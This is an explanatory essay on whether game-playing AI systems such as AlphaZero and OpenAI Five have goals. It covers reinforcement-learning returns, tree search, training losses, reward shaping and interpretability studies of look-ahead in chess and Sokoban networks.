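# Do Game-Playing AI Systems Want to Win? Single-Game Objectives and Goal-Directedness

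## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Game-playing AI systems are computer programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go and the video game Dota 2. The strongest of them beat the best human players, and people readily describe their play in terms of motives, saying, for example, that a program gave up a rook because it wanted the attack. Writers on AI disagree about whether such language is accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use it deliberately. Stockfish, a chess engine, defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, and in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they write that "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, quotes the line and notes that they mean the word in a mundane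 sense, not an emotional one. The researcher Eric Drexler seems to disagree with them. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026 for his newsletter AI Prospects, he writes that training a program to win doesn't teach it "to 'want' to play frequently, or at all".

Two systems from the late 2010s make good test cases. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish without losing any. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep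 Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that it beat the reigning world champions two games to nil in April 2019, and that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against teams from the public in four days of open play.

Both systems play at a superhuman level, and neither has shown any sign of an aim that lasts beyond a game, so people on both sides of a larger argument can cite them. The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* lists things that a player bent on winning might do but a chess program does not: bait weak opponents into mistakes, protest at an illegal move, and look for more games to win. The post's author sees no reason to expect training to win in a narrow domain to produce a system that tries to win in the real world. A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess systems do pursue goals, and are safe because they have so few possible outputs. If the author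 is right, AlphaZero is evidence that great skill at winning can come without any ambition. On the staff member's view it is much weaker evidence, because a system with a wider range of actions might pursue its goal as relentlessly as a chess program does on the board.

### One game of noughts and crosses

The dispute depends on what these systems learned to do, which a very small game can show. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical scores for what happens. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes such a problem with five components: the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward for that change, and a discount factor. In a board game, a state is a position and an action is a move.

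A program plays X in a game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with the squares numbered 1 to 9 row by row from the top left. It takes the centre, 5. Its opponent makes a mistake by answering on an edge, 2. X takes the corner 1, and O has to block the diagonal at 9. X then takes 7, which threatens both the left column and the other diagonal. O can block only one of them and plays 4, so X plays 3 and wins.

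That whole game is one **episode**, a bounded run of the task after which the environment resets, here to an empty board. If the opponent's replies count as part of the environment, the episode has four steps, one for each X. Episodes can be far longer. Berner and colleagues give about 80 moves for a game of chess and roughly 20,000 steps for a game of Dota 2, so a system can plan over a long time within a single episode.

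The **reward** is the number the system receives after each step. In this game it is 0 after the first three moves and +1 after the fourth, which wins. A loss would give −1 and a draw 0. AlphaZero's developers scored finished games with the same three numbers, whereas OpenAI Five also received rewards for events during the game, such as collecting resources.

The **return** is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Write $R_1$ for the reward after the first move, $R_2$ for the reward after the second, and $T$ for the final step. The return from step $t$ is then

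$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T .$$

$\gamma$ is the **discount factor**, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the win above is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, from the empty board and 1 from the position just before the last move. This gives a program an incentive to win quickly. Plaat sets $\gamma$ to 1 for chess and Go, so a win counts the same however long it takes.

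The sum ends at $R_T$ and includes no reward from the next game, which is a separate episode with its own sum. At the terminal step the sum has no terms left, so $G_T = 0$. Sutton and Barto, in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, represent the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of zero. Plaat assigns the result to the final position, so a won position has a value of +1, while Sutton and Barto give the +1 as a reward for the move that reaches that position and assign the position itself a value of 0. Both conventions give a move the same value, and neither counts rewards from later games.

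A **policy** is the rule that maps a situation to a choice of action. It may name one move for each position or give each move a probability; in AlphaZero and OpenAI Five a neural network supplies it, in AlphaZero's case with the help of a search through possible continuations. A **value function** estimates the expected return from a position when the program goes on playing by a given policy. Suppose that from the empty board, against some particular opponent, the program wins 60% of its games, draws 30% and loses 10%. With no discounting the value of the empty board is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5. Values also link up from one step to the next, because the return obeys

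$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, G_{t+1}, \qquad G_T = 0 .$$

The value of an early position therefore depends on the values of the positions after it, and this dependence stops at the end of the game. A program that compares moves by their values is comparing ways this game might go.

Training uses millions of games, but its objective still concerns a single game, because it raises the expected return *per game*, which is an average. A program that wins six games in ten has the same average after a thousand games as after ten thousand, so playing more doesn't improve its result. A total, such as the number of games won in a year, can grow with more games. A preference for a high total is a **cross-game preference**, one whose satisfaction depends on more than one game. Suppose an opponent offers the program ten easy games tomorrow if it loses today's. Judged by the return of today's game, accepting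 is worth −1 and winning is worth +1, so the program should refuse. If it were counting total wins, it should accept. Neither chess nor noughts and crosses has a move for accepting such an offer, which is one reason we can learn so little about cross-game preferences from play on the board.

In **self-play**, a program plays against itself, with the same network choosing moves for both X and O. After the game above, X's moves would be scored +1 and O's moves −1, so training would make the centre opening a little more likely and the reply at 2 a little less likely. One game influences later ones through the training algorithm, which changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) between games or while other games are in progress. The policy does not need to compute anything about those later games for this to happen.

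A **frozen network** is one whose weights the developers have stopped changing. It still turns positions into moves, but scoring a win as +1 no longer affects how it plays the next game. DeepMind used fully trained instances of AlphaZero for its matches against Stockfish, with a separate instance for each kind of game.

### Three questions in one word

With these terms in hand, "does it want to win?" comes apart into questions that call for different evidence.

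The question may be whether the system's behaviour *fits* the goal of winning. An observer can test this from outside by changing the opponent or the starting position and checking whether the system still wins. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in this sense in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define it as behaving as though one wants something, which involves steering reliably towards an outcome and adapting to obstacles, and they leave open whether any feeling goes with it.

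A goal can fit a system's behaviour whether or not anything inside the system *represents* that goal. Suppose a program plays noughts and crosses by searching every sequence of moves to the end of the game. It scores a win +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, then works backwards, assuming that it will choose its best move on each of its turns and that its opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. This program represents winning as the +1 score, and if the +1 and −1 were swapped, the same code would try to lose. Its chosen move in every position could also be copied into a table of at most 19,683 entries, since each of the nine squares has three possible contents. A second program that only looked up moves in this table would play exactly as the first does, but the table contains only positions and moves, and no single entry represents winning.

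Someone's aim did determine what the table contains. A system's **design objective** is what it was trained or selected to do well at, and it can shape every move without appearing anywhere in the machine. The people who build a system may also have other aims. If Anyone Builds It's *The Road to Wanting* separates those aims from what the machine does, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997: its engineers wanted scientific fame, while Deep Blue searched through chess moves and had no aim involving anyone's reputation.

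The computer scientist Lance Fortnow would reject the word at every level of description. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, he argues that a computer only follows its instructions, and that goal-like behaviour is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. A commenter answered that following instructions at a low level might amount to agency at a higher level of description. Both the searching program and the table follow instructions, so Fortnow's premise cannot distinguish them, yet they differ in a way that matters to anyone who wants to change what the program aims at. It is much harder to say which of the two a neural network resembles. It has far fewer weights than there are positions it may meet, so it cannot simply be a table, but that alone does not show that it contains a goal.

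The remaining question is whether the goal *lasts*. Neither version of the noughts-and-crosses program does anything after the final move, and every new game starts from the same empty board. How long a goal lasts does not depend on how sophisticated the system is. The same supplement to the book describes a thermostat that switches on the heating below 70°F and the cooling above 74°F. It can do this for years without making predictions or needing an internal number for the temperature. The searching program represents its goal far more fully but pursues it for only four moves.

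Drexler's remark about playing "frequently, or at all" concerns duration, while the remark about Stockfish concerns fit, so both can be true of the same engine. The remaining disagreement is about how widely to test for fit. The forum post's author concedes that "it is trying to win" predicts AlphaZero's choices among legal chess moves very well. But the description fails when the options include everything a determined competitor might do to win, such as choosing weaker opponents or asking for a rematch, and the author takes this to show that winning was never quite the goal. MIRI's staff member replies that the description fails there because a chess program has only a small set of outputs.

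## How AlphaZero chooses a move, and where winning appears in the computation

AlphaZero consists of a neural network that evaluates positions, a search that uses the network to choose each move, and a training loop that adjusts the network's weights. Training stops before a match, so only the network and the search are used during play. Winning appears in a different form in each part, and "AlphaZero tries to win" describes the search much better than the network or the training loop.

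The network takes a position and returns two outputs. In chess, the input records where the pieces stand now and where they stood in the seven previous positions, the player's colour, the number of moves played, the castling rights, and how close the game is to a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule. One output, $p$, assigns a probability to each of 4,672 encoded chess moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The other, $v$, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the expected result for the player to move.

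### The search

AlphaZero uses a search to improve on simply picking the move with the highest probability in $p$. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. It does this by running simulations, 800 for each move it plays during training. Each simulation follows one line of play down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network supplies $p$ and $v$ for that position, and the search uses $v$ to update the average value of every move along the line. If the line ends in checkmate or a draw, AlphaZero scores the final position using its built-in rules of the game instead of the network's estimate.

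AlphaZero took its rule for choosing which line to follow from AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule in full. For each move $a$ in a position $s$, the search stores a prior $P(s,a)$, which is the network's probability for the move, a visit count $N(s,a)$, which is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions those simulations reached. It then follows the move with the highest value of

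$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) = \frac{c\,\sqrt{n}\;P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

Here $n$ is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position. $Q$ is higher for moves that have led to better positions so far. $U$ is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves the network rates as likely and shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The constant $c$ scales this bonus.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has already made eight visits, and $c$ is 1. The square root of 8 is about 2.83, so the bonus for move A is 0.6 × 2.83 / 7, or about 0.24.

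| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus $U$ | $Q+U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The search follows B. C has no visits yet, so its value starts at 0, the same as a draw. Real programs may use a larger constant. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, set its version of the constant to 2.897 for a 2024 match against Stockfish. With that number in the formula above, the search would still follow B, but C would move ahead of A.

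Now suppose the simulation through B reaches a bad position, which the network evaluates at −0.30. B's average over three visits drops to 0.10. The totals for the next simulation are about 0.36 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.30 for C, so the search goes back to A. A good evaluation would have kept it on B.

When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, at least in matches. If the search had stopped after the first eight simulations, it would have played A, although B had the higher average. The difference between visit count and average value usually matters less with hundreds of simulations, because the bonus shrinks and the visits concentrate on the moves with the highest values.

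At the opponent's turns in the tree, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it plans against a copy of itself.

This search represents winning in much the same way as the noughts-and-crosses program that looked ahead to the end of the game. But most of AlphaZero's scores are learned estimates, because it can rarely search to the end of a game of chess.

### The training loop and the network

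Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, running a search at every turn, and picks its moves in proportion to their visit counts. For each position the program records $\pi$, the share of visits that each move received. When the game ends, it adds $z$, the result (+1, 0 or −1) for the player whose turn it was. The training loop then adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to reduce the loss

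$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $c$ is a small constant unrelated to the one in the search, and the last term only keeps the weights from growing too large.

The first term is a prediction error. If the network gave a position the value 0.4 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.6² = 0.36. A draw would make it 0.16 and a loss 1.96. Over many games from the same position, the $v$ that gives the smallest average error is the average result. For the empty noughts-and-crosses board in the earlier example, that is 0.5.

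The middle term compares the network's move probabilities with the proportions of search visits, and it is smallest when they match. In the three-move example, the eight visits give $\pi$ = (0.75, 0.25, 0), while the network's priors were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Training on that position would make the network a little more likely to suggest A and less likely to suggest B or C.

No term in this loss rewards winning. If the network gives a hopeless position a value of −1 and the player loses, the value error is zero. The network learns to predict the result of the game and the outcome of the search, and it could become very good at both without preferring one result over another.

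The program improves because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to copy the search, which makes the next search better. Silver and colleagues describe this process in AlphaGo Zero as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using those estimates to improve it. The preference for winning enters at the improvement step, through the search. As with the noughts-and-crosses program, swapping the +1 and −1 would reverse the aim, though here the developers would also have to train again from scratch.

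The original AlphaGo used game results more directly than AlphaZero does. Silver (2016), which introduced AlphaGo, describes a stage that trained a network on the outcomes of self-play games to move it towards "the correct goal of winning games" and away from merely predicting expert moves. AlphaZero has no such separate stage.

Winning is also hard to find in the training loop as a quantity that goes up. In self-play, one side's win is the other side's loss, so the average result stays at zero however strong the program becomes. Progress shows only in games against other opponents or earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero's training included such a test, in which a new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. AlphaZero's developers dropped the test and kept updating one network. They designed the whole process to maximize the expected result of a game,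 but no single step of the loop measures how well it does so.

AlphaGo Zero's developers entered its network in a tournament without the search, so that it played whichever move had the highest probability. The network alone reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program reached 5,185. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four. The network alone didn't use $v$ to choose its moves, yet its rating was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. So a program can be very good at winning even without the component that compares outcomes, though researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside related chess networks.

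### The contrast with Stockfish

The Stockfish that AlphaZero played in 2017 also searched a tree, but it scored positions by adding up features designed by people, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a weight that developers had tuned partly by hand. (Later versions use a neural network.) The 2017 version then gave each position the score that would result if both sides played their best moves, whereas AlphaZero averages over the positions in a branch. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out, while Stockfish's method passes the largest error up to the root. Stockfish searched about 70 million chess positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

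In that version of Stockfish, winning itself entered the calculation only where the search reached the end of a game or a position with a known outcome. Everywhere else, the program maximized a score in which an extra rook had value in its own right. AlphaZero has no fixed value for a rook. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) note that the program gives up pieces early for advantages that appear much later, and they quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler on its "very human sense of consistent purpose". That impression has a basis in the computation, because all of AlphaZero's estimates are of the same thing, the final result.

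Chess engines like Stockfish can also use an endgame tablebase, a precomputed record of the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer, and in some with seven. It is a real-world version of the noughts-and-crosses table that held only positions and moves. An engine could begin a winning attack by comparing outcomes and finish it by looking up moves, and its opponent might not notice the switch.

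### What a result of +1 leaves out

AlphaZero's objective includes only the result of the game. People usually also have preferences about how they win, and AlphaZero's lack of these preferences shows in its play.

The margin of victory is the clearest case. Players of Go count points, and a win by half a point is still a win. In the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo made safe moves that gave up points, and commentators wondered whether they were mistakes. Irpan (2016), in *alphago lsd*, writes that AlphaGo had no goal besides winning, and disputes the popular explanation that it would rather win by one point 90% of the time than by ten points 80% of the time. The explanation gets the move right, but AlphaGo had no information about the points and compared only 90% with 80%.

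In *Challenge Match*, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, describes a more dramatic example from the last game of that match. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die. Fan found in the program's data that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. He thought the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, but the dead stones later turned out to have some use. The estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to 92% at move 144, and Lee resigned at move 280. AlphaGo's choice is consistent with a program that is indifferent to points but doesn't prove it, because the estimate would also have stayed steady if AlphaGo had misjudged the exchange. Fan allows that it may have missed a chance to settle the game there.

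A cleaner test is to change the reward, as Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) did in *Leela Zero Score*. They trained Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the difference in points instead of the winner on a 9×9 board. The change matters when a risky move offers a big win. Suppose one move wins by a single point for certain, while another wins by 20 points half the time and loses by 3 the other half. A program that maximizes points prefers the risky move, because its expected margin is 8.5 points. If the program instead maximizes results, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, it prefers the safe move, because the risky one averages 0.

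The trained program behaved much as one would expect from this arithmetic. It played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, and lost 14 of them, although it had been clearly ahead several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to enlarge its lead when a narrow win would have been enough, and lost as a result. It had stopped improving after 1.4 million games of self-play, and it was weaker than a comparable program trained on wins and losses. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a poorly trained player may overreach for reasons unrelated to its reward. The researchers say only that the behaviour may be a direct effect of the training scheme. They also mention KataGo, a successful Go program that gives most weight to winning and treats the score as a secondary target.

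AlphaZero also does not discount later wins, so a slow win counts as much as a fast one. *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a post on a computer-chess forum, describes games in which Leela Chess Zero dominated Stockfish in the middlegame but then gave pieces away for nothing in won endgames. It started to play properly, and won, only when the fifty-move rule threatened to turn the game into a draw.

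A simpler explanation is that the objective does not penalize a sacrifice that preserves the win, and penalizes delay only when it leads to a draw. The network can anticipate such a draw because its inputs include the number of moves without progress. Leela won, although a person who played this way might seem not to care about winning.

Leela Chess Zero was already very good at winning, but its developers had to add a preference for speed separately. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra output that predicts how much longer the game will last. One proposed use was to make the search take the shorter route to a win and reduce "shuffling", moving pieces back and forth without progress. In a forum thread, *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, the contributor Karlson Pfannschmidt wrote that with the right settings the program would favour the quickest win and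 shuffle much less, though this is a developer's description, not a measurement. Haque et al. (2021) list the new output among the enhancements that the original AlphaZero lacked.

The objective also doesn't depend on who the opponent is. Nothing in AlphaZero's input identifies the other player or gives their rating, and the search assumes that they will reply as AlphaZero itself would. A trap that only a beginner would fall into therefore has no special value, even against a beginner. This explains why AlphaZero doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes, one of the items on the forum post's list. It would need some model of its opponent to benefit from baiting them.

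### What carries over to the next game

During training, a game leaves behind its recorded positions, which the training loop uses for a while, and the weight changes that result from them. AlphaGo Zero drew these positions from its latest 500,000 games. The search tree lasts for much less time. After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept only the branch for the move played, with its statistics, and it started each game with a new tree.

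Some features of training do accept a worse chance in one game to benefit others. The developers add random noise to the priors at the root of the search and sometimes let the program play moves it has visited less, so that it tries a wider range of positions. This may make it lose the current game, but it produces better data for later ones. Resigning can never improve the result of a single game, because it makes a loss certain. Yet AlphaZero resigned in the 2017 matches when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, and AlphaGo Zero resigned lost games in self-play to save computing time. Its developers played out a tenth of the games to the end to check that fewer than 5% of the resignations threw away a game it could have won. These trade-offs serve the developers' interest in the whole run of games, but the search does not take them into account when it compares moves.

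AlphaZero values a certain draw at 0 and an even gamble between a win and a loss also at 0. A human player who needs only a draw in the last game to win the match would take the draw, and one who is a point behind would gamble. AlphaZero has no input for the match score, so the score plays no part in its choice of moves. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In some further games, its developers randomized its openings slightly to avoid repeating the same game, and accepted that it would lose more often.

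What the weights have learned does not extend to other kinds of game. Plaat points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, although the same algorithm can learn either. Once its weights are frozen, AlphaZero starts every game with the same network and a new search tree, and its inputs do not include the results of earlier games. Whether training could still give a network some reason to influence later games is a separate question from what the finished program computes.

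## OpenAI Five and networks that play without search

AlphaZero compares outcomes in a search that its developers wrote, so we can easily identify the step where a win counts for more than a loss. OpenAI Five had no search. OpenAI (2018) described a network that takes in the current state of the game and immediately outputs an action. If OpenAI Five ever compared courses of play, it did so inside the network, using a method that came from training and that nobody had written down.

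Five copies of the same network, with about 159 million weights, controlled the five heroes (characters) on a team. Each copy acted 7.5 times a second. At every step it received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see, and it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Most of the weights belonged to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. Fog hides much of the Dota 2 map, so the network needed some memory of what it had seen earlier. Hand-written rules made a few decisions, such as which items a hero bought.

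The network had two outputs, a policy and a value function. OpenAI trained both with Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, on games the network played against itself (80%) or one of its older versions (20%). Training made actions more likely when the stretch of play containing them earned more reward than the value function had predicted, and less likely when it earned less. Reward therefore changed the policy directly, whereas AlphaZero's policy only learns to copy its search. The value function was used only in training, and during a match the heroes' actions came from the policy alone.

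### Rewards for gold, towers and staying alive

Berner and colleagues state their goal as a policy with the highest possible chance of beating professional players. But a single result after 20,000 steps gives little information about which of those steps helped, so they also rewarded events along the way. They drew up the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game. These are some of the entries:

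| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | +6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | +2 | The hero who gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

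The developers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and they wanted to reduce the total reward. Anyone who read the list of rewards as a record of what the system liked and disliked would wrongly conclude that it disliked killing enemies.

The base reward for destroying a barracks is larger than the reward for winning, but the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger as a game goes on, and without this correction the late game would have outweighed the early game in training. After thirty minutes the factor is 0.6³ = 0.216, so a barracks brings 1.3 while a win still brings 5. The developers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that a gain for one side was always a loss for the other.

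A setting called "team spirit" determined how far the heroes shared their rewards. If $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earns and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho ,$$

where $\tau$ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero gains 1,000 gold at the start of a game and the others gain nothing. The average is 1.2. With $\tau$ at 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 4.56 and each teammate receives 0.36. With $\tau$ at 1, all five receive 1.2. OpenAI raised the setting from 0.3 to 1 during training, because low values made it easier for the network to learn individual fighting skills and high values matched what the team needed. Blitz, a professional commentator who had played against an early version, said that it felt like "five selfless players". Part of what he noticed was probably this setting.

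The developers also tried rewarding only wins and losses. In a small-scale run without intermediate rewards, the network learned much more slowly but reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The developers' hand-written bot rated about 105, and the version that beat the world champions rated 254. The network trained only on wins and losses played the opening less well but seemed to coordinate its fights better late in the game. The extra rewards were therefore not necessary for competent play, but OpenAI Five as it played in 2019 had trained on them for ten months.

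The difference between the shaped reward and winning mattered at least once. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unaltered version. The developers believe that training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward, which training optimized, stayed about the same.

### A horizon of fourteen minutes

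OpenAI Five's objective also discounted the future, which AlphaZero's does not. Its discount factor, $\gamma$, applied at every step, and a step lasted 0.133 seconds. A reward loses half its weight after $n$ steps, where

$$\gamma^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma} .$$

For $\gamma = 0.998$, an early setting, the half-life $n$ is about 346 steps, or 46 seconds. OpenAI gives the same half-life in its announcement and says it raised $\gamma$ to 0.9997 during that training run, which increased the half-life to about five minutes.

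Berner and colleagues describe the discount by its horizon, which is the length of a step divided by $1-\gamma$. Over the course of training they raised the horizon from 1 minute to 14 minutes, so the final $\gamma$ was about 0.99984 and the half-life was a little under ten minutes.

Games last about 45 minutes on average. In the first minute, with a 14-minute horizon, a win at the end of such a game is discounted to about 4% of its value, so its +5 reward counts as 0.2. The team could get the same reward by collecting about 170 gold immediately. With the original one-minute horizon, the win would have counted for practically nothing. Early in a game, the objective consisted almost entirely of gold, experience, survival and buildings, and the result weighed heavily only near the end.

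Even so, the system was not short-sighted by the standards of the time. OpenAI observed it giving up gold to group its heroes and take towers, as professional teams do, and took this as evidence that it was optimizing over a long period. In a later experiment, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. The agent won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. But however long the horizon, the return only counts rewards up to the end of the game.

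### Competence without comprehension

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished a system's design objective from the goals that the system itself wants to achieve. He gave the example of insects, which have evolved instincts that sustain complex societies without any insect needing to understand the society. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo thought this was probably also true of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. In his view, they were good at their design objectives without understanding what these were or how their actions served them.

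Ngo also thought that behaviour could not settle such questions, because almost any behaviour can be described as maximizing something. One has to look at how the system arrives at its actions. To understand how an action serves an objective, a network must at least predict the action's results, and that prediction must influence whether it takes the action.

OpenAI's developers had asked a version of this question. When a hero attacks a tower, does the network plan to destroy it, or is it only doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds? They trained small networks to read the LSTM's internal state and predict later events, such as whether a given hero would soon help to destroy a given building. These predictors could not alter the main network, so they could only pick up information that was already there. In the first game against the world champions, they sometimes predicted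 that all five heroes would join an attack, and all five did. When the predictors left out one or two heroes, the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map. At one point two heroes attacked a tower, and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose, then fell to zero after the opponents chased them away.

So the network's state did contain information about what its heroes would do over the next couple of minutes, but that information could predict their actions without influencing them. To show that a prediction guides play, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the play changes. Berner and colleagues did not report doing this.

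OpenAI did train another predictor to estimate the chance of winning, and a separate program tried to maximize that estimate when choosing heroes, which the teams do in turns before a Dota 2 match. OpenAI computed the estimate for all 4.9 million possible pairings of teams from its pool of 17 heroes. The drafting program then worked through the choices, assuming that the opponents would always make the reply that was worst for OpenAI Five. The noughts-and-crosses program chose its moves the same way. OpenAI therefore used an explicit search for a win during the draft but not during the match.

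### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have since done this kind of experiment on other networks. Leela Chess Zero's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, can play without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version that rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it plays this way.

They began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller version of it did not, because they expected look-ahead to matter most in hard positions. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The network is given only the position before these moves. If it finds the knight move by looking ahead, its choice should already depend on information about h4.

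The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the board's 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version in which the solution no longer worked. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. This technique, activation patching, measures how much the network's answer depends on the activations for that square.

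Patching the square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle reduced the odds by an average equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. This comparison excluded the altered square and the square of the first move, where large effects were expected.

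They also found one component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. A single number in that component controls this flow, out of some 1.5 million numbers of the same kind in the network. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by more than the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier that read the network's activations correctly predicted the player's best second move 92% of the time.

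This is much better evidence than OpenAI's predictions, because changing the stored information changed the move. It applies to the positions the researchers selected, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The results were also stronger where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, as after a sacrifice, which happens in 83% of the selected puzzles but only 47% of the original collection.

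In a later study of Leela, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several lines of play, but how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles it calls "forgotten" and argues that learned habits can override what the look-ahead finds.

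*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far, breaks down the whole computation of one Leela network into simpler components that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to a player's own pawns. In the position it examines most closely, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29%, lower than the 36% it gave to a pawn capture.

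The researchers showed which information the network was using. When they made it register the h7 pawn as defended by a rook, the probability of the mating move fell to 9%, as it should. But when they removed White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, the probability rose to 92%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the component that detected it had almost the same effect. They attribute this to the network giving too much weight to defence.

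A search like AlphaZero's would have corrected this as soon as one of its simulations reached the checkmate, but the network alone has no such step. Lin and colleagues found components that respond when the position is very good or very bad for the player, so the network represents how the game stands. They also found that the two leading moves in a position depend on largely separate sets of components, with an average overlap of about 7%, which suggests that the network computes support for several moves in parallel. The network they describe has a sophisticated way of recognizing strong moves, including some look-ahead, but it can choose a modest capture over an immediate win. They studied only one version of Leela, and their account of the missed mate comes from a single position.

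### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

Leela is also an imperfect comparison for OpenAI Five because engines of its kind learn to imitate the results of a search, so any look-ahead in the network might be a compressed copy of that search. OpenAI Five had no search to imitate, so a better comparison is a network that learned from rewards alone. Researchers have examined one that plays Sokoban.

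In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is a recurrent network that runs its computation three times before each action. It has no search procedure and no built-in model of the game.

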